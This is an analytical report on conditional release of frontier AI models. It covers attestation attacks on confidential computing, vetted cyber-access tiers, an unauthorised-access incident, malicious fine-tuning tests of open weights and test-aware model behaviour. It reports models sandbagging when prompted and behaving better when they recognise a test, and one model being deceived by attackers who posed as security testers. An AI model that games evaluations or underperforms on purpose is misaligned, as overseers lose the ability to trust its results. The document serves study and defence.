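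1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%.

If better precautions cut the risk at each site to 0.1%, the risk that at least one of the 50 sites is compromised falls to about 5%. An attacker needs to compromise only one site, so this is effectively a 1-of-50 threshold scheme. Terms that are reasonable for a developer's first customer may therefore be wrong for its fiftieth.

### Location checks, known operators and revocation

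Since software can't repair the existing chips, most of the replies try to establish where a machine is and who runs it.

An ordinary attestation doesn't show who physically controls the hardware or whether they protect it from tampering. One overview calls this layer custody and distinguishes it from protected execution and measurement of the software. Processor makers supply those other two layers, but somebody else has to vouch for custody of the machine. Such vouching was uneven in the first half of 2026.

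| Host | Does anyone vouch for who holds the machine? |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Yes, Microsoft signs |
| Amazon Nitro | Yes, Amazon signs, but the system does not encrypt memory |
| Google Cloud, standard confidential machines | No, though Google was reportedly working on it |
| OVH, OpenMetal and similar hosts | No |
| Phala Cloud | Partly, through human witnesses |

Intel has published a standard way to fill the gap, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. Any hosting company could use it, but the tools had not shipped when the overview appeared, and AMD had announced no equivalent. An alliance called Proof of Cloud instead sends human witnesses to verify that a provider has a particular machine. A stolen key can't be used to fake this evidence, but someone has to visit every processor, and the more automated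 versions the alliance planned were not yet running.

According to SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, researchers found in 2026 that an attacker could divert an attested connection, so that the client checks a genuine, healthy server but sends its data, encrypted, to a malicious one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, among other systems, and received a high severity rating. A key broker faces the same danger if the key can go to a different machine from the one it checked.

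The blockchain networks mostly responded by admitting only known operators. Before the attacks, several had let anyone with a valid attestation join. The WireTap researchers recommended against this, and the overview found that every network that published a response either already had admission rules beyond attestation or added them. Secret Network, for example, lets machines hosted by Azure join automatically, because Microsoft vouches for them, but requires a vote or a place on an approved list for the rest. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter version in which users approve individual processors they know are in secure places.

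These measures would help an AI company much less than they help a blockchain network. They keep out unknown operators who forge attestations using servers outside a recognized data center, but an AI company's customer is already known, and its processors would be on the approved list. A location check would confirm only that the bank's machine is in the bank, so it gives real protection only if a third party the developer trusts, such as a large cloud company, runs the building. Some customers who want their data kept in one country could accept that arrangement, but those who insist on their own servers could not.

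Revocation withdraws trust from a stolen key. NVIDIA's verifier rejects revoked certificates, and under Intel's scheme an operator can reset a processor to give it a new identity, after which forgeries made under the old identity fail. Both measures depend on someone noticing the theft and reporting it, and if the customer stole the key, the customer would be the one who had to report it. Revocation can still stop the next release, which is useful when a developer ships a new model every few months, but it can't recover weights that have already been released.

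Intel (2026) describes a service that attests a protected virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs in one procedure. Combining the checks should make it harder to leave one out by mistake, but it probably would not defeat a TEE.fail forgery, because the processor's half of the evidence could still be false.

**Redesigned memory encryption** is the only one of these responses that addresses the cause. Chuang and colleagues blame a change chipmakers made when they moved the technology from personal computers to servers. To raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, chipmakers adopted a simpler form of encryption that always encrypts the same data in the same way. The older form was stronger but did not scale, and the researchers say that combining its strength with the newer form's capacity needs more research. Any solution would protect only new processors. A separate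 effort to build open hardware that resists physical probing is years from production.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard specifically for model weights. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, told Pogorelec that the standard "protects the model from the customer". Siddique explains how it works in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

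The manifest is a signed file that identifies the weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence that a machine must present before it gets the key. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key-release service, both sign it. The broker stores the identity of the approved manifest in advance, so a requester can't substitute a more lenient policy that also has valid signatures. The choice of custodian matters because a customer who acted as its own custodian would control both the machine and the release of the key.

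Much of the rest resembles NVIDIA's flow, with two additions. First, the broker seals the model's key so that only the machine that produced the attestation can open it. Relaying another machine's evidence should therefore yield nothing readable. This addresses the same kind of problem as the diverted connections, but seven attempts to bind evidence to a connection have failed, which is a good reason to want outside analysis of this method. Second, permission to use the key expires. The protected software must renew it on a schedule or stop serving the model and wipe the key.

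Siddique ran the public example with two requests. The broker released the key for the approved software and refused it for a modified version, whose measurement was not on the list. All 91 of the standard's tests also passed. Siddique acknowledges that these results establish little. The example uses made-up attestations and a placeholder key, while the tests use made-up certificates, omit the cryptographic verification of GPUs, and were run by OPAQUE itself. The results show that the release logic works as its designers intended. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence, but it doesn't cover servers that a hostile customer physically controls.

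The specification has not reached version 1.0, and Siddique lists further limits. An approved measurement identifies the software but does not make it safe, so an approved program that has a function for exporting the weights still has it after attestation. Changing a key's status in the code does not by itself wipe the key from memory, and renewal needs a reliable clock.

TEE.fail exposed the most serious limit. Pogorelec reports that a valid signature does not show whether the key is authorised or was extracted from the hardware by an attacker, and OPAQUE refers readers to the research on physical attacks without claiming to have solved the problem. Expiring permission gives a developer leverage over a customer who stops paying or lets the software fall out of date, because the approved program will shut itself down. It does not work against a customer who obtained the key with a forged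 attestation, because that customer would be running some other program, with no instruction to wipe anything.

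## Restricted models opened to vetted users

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers, where customers can't open the machine, can still make a release conditional by relaxing the model's safeguards for users who meet certain requirements. It can later withdraw the added capability because the users never receive the weights.

In June 2026, Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*. Fable 5 is available to the public and passes questions about cybersecurity and some other subjects to a less capable model. Approved organisations get Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards.

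Companies use these access tiers mostly for cybersecurity because it is often hard to tell from a request in that field whether it is harmful. A bank and a thief may both ask a model to find flaws in the bank's software, and the correct technical answer is the same for both, so the developer has to consider who is asking.

### From chosen partners to applications

Anthropic announced an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026, but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions about 40 other organisations.

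In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any of their code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An impostor would struggle to fake that potential for harm, since outsiders can usually tell whether an organisation runs a power grid. But this condition doesn't verify the individual employee who logs in.

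Hand-picking partners also doesn't scale. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to need such tools, and it now takes applications through its Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. The table shows the two programmes as the companies describe them in late 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the company asks for |
|---|---|---|
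| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID for individuals, business details for organisations, and a description of the security work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Also professional evidence, background checks and stricter security |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Also authority to test critical systems, and an account of what the tier below won't allow |
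| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity or organisational checks and the intended use; individuals also need a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | A review of the organisation, its abilities and its planned work |

Red teams attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets specific evidence requirements for them. An established testing firm needs one item in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without one must show a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services and a recent document from its client work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a public registry, and warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn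 profile usually isn't enough. A company also checks at the source when it calls a police station on a number it obtained independently.

Some other requirements are weaker than they sound. Organisations must "attest" that they have certain security controls, but here that means only stating it, without a hardware signature as proof. Anthropic does enforce a few controls in software. In its developer console, for example, a Red Team workspace stays inactive until the customer turns off API keys, the reusable passwords that programs use to reach a model.

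OpenAI publishes less about what evidence it would accept. It weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Approval for Blue relaxes the safeguards on some models, but GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest general model, keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer is approved for Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI released in November 2026, requires a further approval, and customers can reach it through the API only from approved internet addresses.

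### The April 2026 incident

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg cited an unnamed person and documents it had seen, and the group gave it screenshots and a live demonstration as evidence. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly used that person's access and worked out where to find the model.

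Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or beyond that vendor. In its statement, it did not confirm how many people were involved, how long they had been using the model or what they had done with it, and it did not address the source's claim that the group could also use other unreleased models.

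Bloomberg's source said that the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity. SiliconANGLE adds that the group reportedly avoided offensive tasks to avoid detection. Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation, so the details still come mostly from that one source. It is unclear whether Anthropic knew about the access before journalists asked.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the failure came after Glasswing's partners were chosen, and the group did not deceive the people who chose them by posing as a bank or a software company. Instead, a valid login served as evidence that an authorised person was using the model. Discord similarly took a genuine police account as evidence that a police officer was using it. But the Glasswing contractor may have shared the access willingly, in which case a stronger password would not have helped.

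Part of the incident may have been a bypass rather than a falsified trigger. If the contractor had permission to test other models but not Mythos, the vendor's environment lacked a check it should have had, and the group didn't need to falsify anything.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, who thought that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". A simple calculation supports his view, as it did for a model installed at 50 customers' sites. If 3,000 people have access, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of sharing that access or losing control of it, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 95%.

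A developer can stop a leak of access, unlike a leak of weights, so how long each leak lasts matters more. The 3,000 users would produce about three leaks a year. If each lasted two weeks, the reported minimum for the April leak, outsiders would have 42 days of use in total. If the developer caught each leak within a day, outsiders would have at most three days. Detection that fast would reduce exposure as much as making leaks 14 times rarer. But an attack program that the model wrote on the first day would still work after the developer closed the account.

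The risk was already known. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on workshops with evaluators, AI companies and security specialists in late 2025. It lists seven risks of giving outside evaluators access, including compromised credentials and persistent access. It recommends established precautions, such as giving each person only the access they need, for a limited time. It also warns that developers who restrict access too much prevent evaluators from doing their work, which is a false refusal with consequences for safety.

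Anthropic's current customer rules would make a similar leak harder. Red Team Access allows at most 75 users per organisation, and they must use company accounts on devices the organisation controls. But the April access reportedly came through a contractor that tested models for Anthropic, and customer rules would not necessarily cover such a contractor.

### Identity, employer and intent

Identity is the easiest condition for these programmes to establish. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes two controls. A government ID check first links a real person to an account. A physical security key then protects each login, which makes it much harder for a thief to get in with a stolen password. Neither control stops the account's owner from logging in and letting someone else use the model.

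The verifier can also make mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive it. OpenAI says it corrected a technical issue in its verification process and withdrew access from the affected individual accounts, whose owners then had to reapply. It does not say whether any ineligible users had gained access. The episode shows the advantage of revocable access, although any honest users who were affected lost their tools through no fault of their own.

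OpenAI also uses a time delay to protect identities it has already verified. A user who has lost every security key can start account recovery with a saved code but must then wait 48 hours. The same wait applies to an impostor with a stolen code.

An applicant's employer is harder to establish, though registries and accreditation bodies provide evidence from a source other than the applicant. A determined group can invent a company, as the thieves who robbed Drift did. Requiring a registration to be a year old would slow such a group, but a state intelligence service can plan a year ahead or buy an existing firm. People also change jobs, so an employer check done in January may be out of date by June. Other personal facts, such as nationality, can be harder still to check at short notice. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic shut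 off both models for every customer, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

The programmes cannot check an applicant's intent against a registry. Applicants to both describe their planned work, and Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but a dishonest team would give the same confirmation as an honest one. Anthropic also prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent" in every tier, which will catch only people who disclose that intent.

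The best evidence of intent is what people do with the model after its release. This is probably the strongest reason for Anthropic's rule that participants must normally let it retain their data, although some organisations are exempt. Even a complete log can be inconclusive, because an authorised test of a hospital's network may look exactly like an attack if the log doesn't include the contract that permits it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay "within the scope that researchers set" (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). That restrains an AI agent that might otherwise act on other systems, but a dishonest researcher can include systems in the scope that they have no permission to test.

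### When the user only states a purpose

Most people who use AI models are never vetted, so the model has to judge their purpose from the conversation. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, after telling the model that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests.

A claim that takes no effort to make can even be evidence against the person making it. Suppose that one in every 1,000 people who ask for help with a certain technique means harm, and that 30% of the honest ones say they are professional testers, while the harmful one always does. Among those who make the claim, there is one harmful user for every 300 honest ones, so someone who makes it is about three times as likely to mean harm as the average person asking.

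Now suppose the developer checks identity and employer instead, and 95% of honest users pass but only 5% of harmful ones do. The share of harmful users among those who pass falls to about one in 19,000. These figures are invented, and the least restricted tier will attract the people who most want to misuse it. Still, evidence is useful only to the extent that it is easier for honest people to produce than for dishonest ones.

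Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, tells Claude to assume by default that it is not talking with Anthropic, and to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company. Without such a rule, anyone could claim the developer's authority by typing its name. The constitution also tells Claude to be more cautious about instructions that unlock behaviour than about instructions to be more careful. This makes sense because wrongly believing a request for extra care usually does little harm.

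Under its constitution, Claude can consider the reasons ordinary users give for a request. The constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response across all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. The constitution also holds that people who lie to get help take on part of the responsibility for the harm. This is a fair judgement about blame, and US law treats companies that answer forged police requests in good faith in much the same way, but it does not help the victim.

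### Is vetting worth it?

Vetting can give defenders a tool before attackers have anything as good. Anthropic reported in June that Glasswing's partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. These results show that access helped defenders, but not that restricting it was necessary, since defenders could have found the same flaws after a public release.

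The case for restriction depends on timing. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Vetting therefore gives defenders some months, which help only if they use them to repair software, because attackers who catch up can still exploit flaws that were found but not fixed. Anthropic says that the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws.

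People do share and steal credentials, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that the company's checks will not prevent all misuse. But a barrier that stops most attackers can be worthwhile if the developer can close the gaps it finds. OpenAI also makes most customers cover third parties' losses, without the usual cap on liability, if someone uses their approved credentials in breach of its terms. This gives a bank a strong reason to guard its logins, but gives little reason to a shell company with no assets.

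Small defenders have a more serious complaint. Glasswing's first partners included some of the world's richest companies, while volunteers write much of the software everyone depends on. In response, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Both companies have also opened their lower tiers to individuals. But subsidies don't help people who lack the right documents. Independent researchers cannot apply for either company's red-team tier, however skilled they are, and Daybreak is not available in every region.

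Waiting times cause false refusals too. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. A hospital that first applies while hackers are in its network would probably get an answer too late. A faster process for emergencies would fix this, but it would also give impostors the same advantage they have with emergency data requests. Hospitals would do better to apply before they need the tool, and the companies could encourage them to.

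The remaining objection is that a private company decides whom to trust. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the programmes as a new centre of power, because access to models gives security firms a competitive advantage. Rejected applicants have little recourse. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, and Anthropic invites people to reapply after seven days. Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since a detailed explanation would help a forger fix a rejected application, but it also hides the company's mistakes and biases.

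Anthropic reviews applications for its highest tier together with the US government. The government may know things about an applicant that Anthropic does not, but joint review also gives one government influence over which foreign defenders get the strongest tools. An independent body that set the criteria and heard appeals would better address the complaint about power, but it would be no better at detecting a false identity or purpose unless it also had better evidence.

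## Weights published after a safety test

A company can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, whereas it can close a vetted user's account once it learns that an impostor is using it. It therefore has to decide before publication whether the model would be safe for anyone to have, including people who will retrain it, and it usually bases that decision on test results.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

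If-then commitments are supposed to constrain the decision to release a model's weights. A developer names a dangerous ability before any of its models has it, chooses tests that should reveal it, and promises what it will do about each result. A high score might oblige the company to add safeguards or stop work, while a low one might permit a release. Fixing the rule early matters because a company with a finished model has already spent heavily on it and has a strong incentive to interpret an ambiguous score favorably.

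Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, followed this pattern. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and the protections each required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has thresholds called High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI first classified a model as Critical in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. The company judged that Astra, given the right tools, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework therefore required stronger safeguards for Astra.

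Developers cannot ethically test directly whether a model enables novices to make a weapon, so they use substitutes, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure failed. A threshold based on these questions is useful only to the extent that a model's results on them predict the real danger.

### Degrees of openness

A developer unsure about publishing a model's weights can share the model in other ways. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that openness should depend on demonstrated safety and describes four possible outcomes.

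| Outcome | Who gets what | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone can download the weights | Most current systems, if a credible standard rates them as low-risk |
| Verified download | Only credentialed researchers can download the weights | Frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but offer clear scientific benefits |
| Sandbox | Researchers can experiment with the model but never hold the weights | Broader, lower-risk experimentation |
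| No release | Nobody outside gets access | Models that the developer cannot release safely |

The scheme is more a direction than a procedure, because it does not attach a particular test or score to any of the outcomes. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds and document the tests. They also recommend safety cases, structured arguments that connect a precise claim about a system to the evidence for it. This leaves the hardest work undone, but the company that wants to release the model would at least no longer choose the test and pass mark.

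Verified download looks like the least stable of the four options. Özcan and colleagues compare it to biomedical archives such as UK Biobank, which give data only to approved researchers who must protect it. But if even one researcher passes on the weights, the verified download becomes an open release. A developer should therefore require almost as much evidence for this option as for publication. A sandbox avoids the problem because researchers never have a copy to leak.

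### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Developers of other recent open models had estimated possible harms by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are weak evidence of possible harms when anyone can retrain the model. Before gpt-oss was released, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues instead tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could and measured how dangerous it became (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

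The team called this malicious fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a narrower purpose. The team assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good infrastructure and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. It first trained the model to stop refusing requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while the model's general abilities held up. The team then trained one version for biology, with a web browser, and another for cybersecurity, on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. It kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

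| Test | Result after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | Rose from 0 to above the approximate expert baseline of 20% |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Still below the expert baseline |
| Biology tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit | Similar on average to o3, a closed OpenAI model, and about 3–5 points above the open model DeepSeek R1 |
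| Professional hacking challenges | Slightly higher, but within the margin of error, and below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | 0% without hints |

Refusals are poor evidence that a model lacks knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the model scored zero on the written questions because it refused to answer them, and that score greatly understated its knowledge.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) assesses whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI then released the model.

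The answer to the first question depends heavily on OpenAI's earlier judgment that o3 was below High. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was roughly as capable as o3 or less capable, so it was probably below High too. Any mistake about o3 would carry over to gpt-oss. In biology, the margin for error may have been small, because OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

The comparison with other open models is cautious. OpenAI compared a worst-case, fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with the other models as published, which probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

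The standard itself has a weakness. A model that is slightly more capable than anything people can already download adds little risk, but the same will be true of the next one. Suppose each new open model beats the last by four points, about the lead that fine-tuned gpt-oss had over DeepSeek R1 on the outside tests. After ten releases, open models would score 40 points higher, even though no developer had taken a large step. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should consider absolute risk as well. Absolute risk can also change quickly. In August 2025, every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity, and about a year later Astra reached Critical.

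### Tests that are too weak

A developer can get a reassuring test result without dishonesty by not trying hard enough. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they might have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training sets were fairly small and included no real examples of previously unknown software flaws, and they gave the model only basic tools. They were a well-funded team using OpenAI's best training methods, so a less motivated developer could miss much more.

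To see how much this matters, suppose that 20% of the models developers want to publish are too dangerous, and that a test passes 95% of the safe ones.

| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance that a model which passes is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11.6% |
| 90% | 2.6% |
| 96% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

In this example, a developer that wants to be 99% sure a model isn't dangerous before publishing it needs a test that catches slightly more than 96% of dangerous models. No developer knows where its own tests belong in this table, because measuring that would require a collection of models already known to be dangerous.

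The developer is usually also the verifier. OpenAI designed the attack on gpt-oss, ran most of the tests, interpreted the results and wanted to release the model. SecureBio helped with some of the tests, and outside experts gave feedback. But as Özcan and colleagues pointed out shortly before the release, OpenAI was using an internal framework with no external oversight. In effect, OpenAI could decide alone whether the condition for release had been met.

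OpenAI still published far more than it had to. According to Özcan and colleagues, Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 models in 2025 without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. Outsiders can criticise OpenAI's tests because they can read them, and this should not make gpt-oss look worse than a model whose developer published nothing.

### Tests known in advance

Knowing the questions beforehand can distort a test in either direction. A model that has seen the answers looks more capable than it is, which leads to a false refusal when the ability is dangerous. To prevent this, Wallace and colleagues blocked websites that contained solutions to the hacking challenges and had biologists write new questions from laboratory procedures that were not online.

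False releases are the greater worry. A developer that knows which questions will decide whether a model is released could, deliberately or not, lower the model's score on them without removing the ability they are supposed to measure. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved some other biology data. If this had lowered the scores, but an attacker could easily restore the knowledge, the tests would have made the model look safer than it was.

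Wallace and colleagues checked for this by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained without the same reduction in biology data. The two performed about equally well in biology. So the reduction apparently gave little protection, but it also didn't make the test results look misleadingly safe. The team did not try adding the filtered documents back, and they acknowledge that doing so might make the model more capable.

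Secret questions would help, but a completely secret test is hard for outsiders to trust. Özcan and colleagues complain that Anthropic did not disclose the specific tests and thresholds behind its warning that Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A reasonable compromise is to publish the threshold and the method but have an outside body keep the questions secret. The developer then can't change the threshold after seeing the score or prepare for particular questions.

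### Models that recognise a test

On 2 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

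AISI's post is about how well people can monitor AI agents at work, and the 96% figure does not measure cheating on capability tests. A model that recognises a test might try harder, as students usually do in an exam. Recognition would lead to a false release only if the model also performed worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) addressed this more directly. According to a law firm's summary, CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but had no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. That was reassuring about the models of the time, but it can't rule out spontaneous underperformance in models released a year later that are much more alert to being tested.

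The evidence that recognition changes behaviour is stronger. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task designed to tempt a model into an improper shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, Fable 5.2's drop is large enough that a developer should not assume a good score on a recognisable behaviour test will carry over to ordinary use.

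cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2 scored high for awareness of being tested, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. A high score is supposed to mean that the awareness affected a concrete choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, readers don't know how far to discount the other results.

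This problem probably matters less for published weights than for models that stay on a developer's servers. A hosted model's good behaviour is one of its safeguards, so a misleading behaviour test undermines the case for releasing it. With published weights, an attacker can retrain the behaviour, so the important question is what the model can do.

Malicious fine-tuning may also make sandbagging less likely, because it rewards the model for succeeding at the dangerous task, but does not rule it out. The gpt-oss experiment was not designed to detect sandbagging, and honest users who run the downloaded model unchanged still depend on it to behave as well as it did in the tests.

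### When a rival has already released

Developers' safety frameworks can also make safeguards depend on what other companies do. When it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It promised to first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed". It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

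The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2025). It may not last in this form, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company was still applying the existing one when it classified Astra two weeks later.

Anthropic also changed its position on 24 February, when it announced a third version of its policy, which it describes as voluntary (Anthropic, 2026). Some critics objected that a previously unconditional promise to pause would now depend on what other companies did. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

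The argument for such clauses is much the same as the one behind OpenAI's second question about gpt-oss. If attackers can already use an equally dangerous model, one company's restraint may protect nobody. That company may also lose customers and influence, and its least careful competitor may come to dominate the field.

The strength of this argument depends on whether both models would reach the same attackers. Suppose a rival's model creates a 2% chance per year of a catastrophic attack. A second model adds no risk if the same people would use either one, but if it reaches a separate group that is equally dangerous, the risk rises to 1 − 0.98², or almost 4%. Separate groups are quite plausible when the models differ in price, language or ease of use.

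Another danger is a race to the bottom. If every developer may relax its safeguards to just above those of the most careless one, the most careless developer effectively sets the standard for the industry. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective slows the decline but does not prevent it, because a developer can be slightly safer than a reckless competitor and still be unsafe.

The trigger is also easy to get wrong, even without a forger. OpenAI itself confirms whether the condition holds, and OpenAI is the company that would benefit if it did. The evidence can be misleading too. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek's updated R1, an open model, outperformed Claude Opus 4 on general benchmarks in July 2025, shortly after Anthropic had flagged Opus 4 as potentially high-risk. Someone could easily have concluded that an equally dangerous model was already available to everyone. But general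 benchmarks don't measure the ability to help with weapons. On the biology tests run with SecureBio, R1 scored below fine-tuned gpt-oss, which OpenAI judged not to have reached High. (Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune R1, so its worst case could be higher than its score suggests.)

An outside verifier would make these clauses more credible. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by late 2025, and an institute like it could test the rival's model and examine its safeguards. This is easiest when the rival has published its weights, because anyone can then run the tests. For a hosted model, the institute would need the rival's cooperation, and a rival that has neglected its safeguards may not want to cooperate.

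Even a well-verified clause should apply only to models a developer hosts. If the rival later fixes its safeguards or withdraws its model, the developer can tighten its own filters again, but it can't take back weights it published in response.

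## The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it after release, and a government can force the developer to do so. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after releasing them. The trigger for this use of the department's override power was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

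The report was genuine. The technique worked, and Anthropic later blocked it. Officials and the company disagreed about how much danger it revealed.

### From release to restoration

Fable 5, the public version, runs with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block risky cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only vetted partners in Project Glasswing could use it. The 12 June times in this table are Eastern and come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

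| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls administration officials about its researchers' report |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
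| 26 June | The department lets a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

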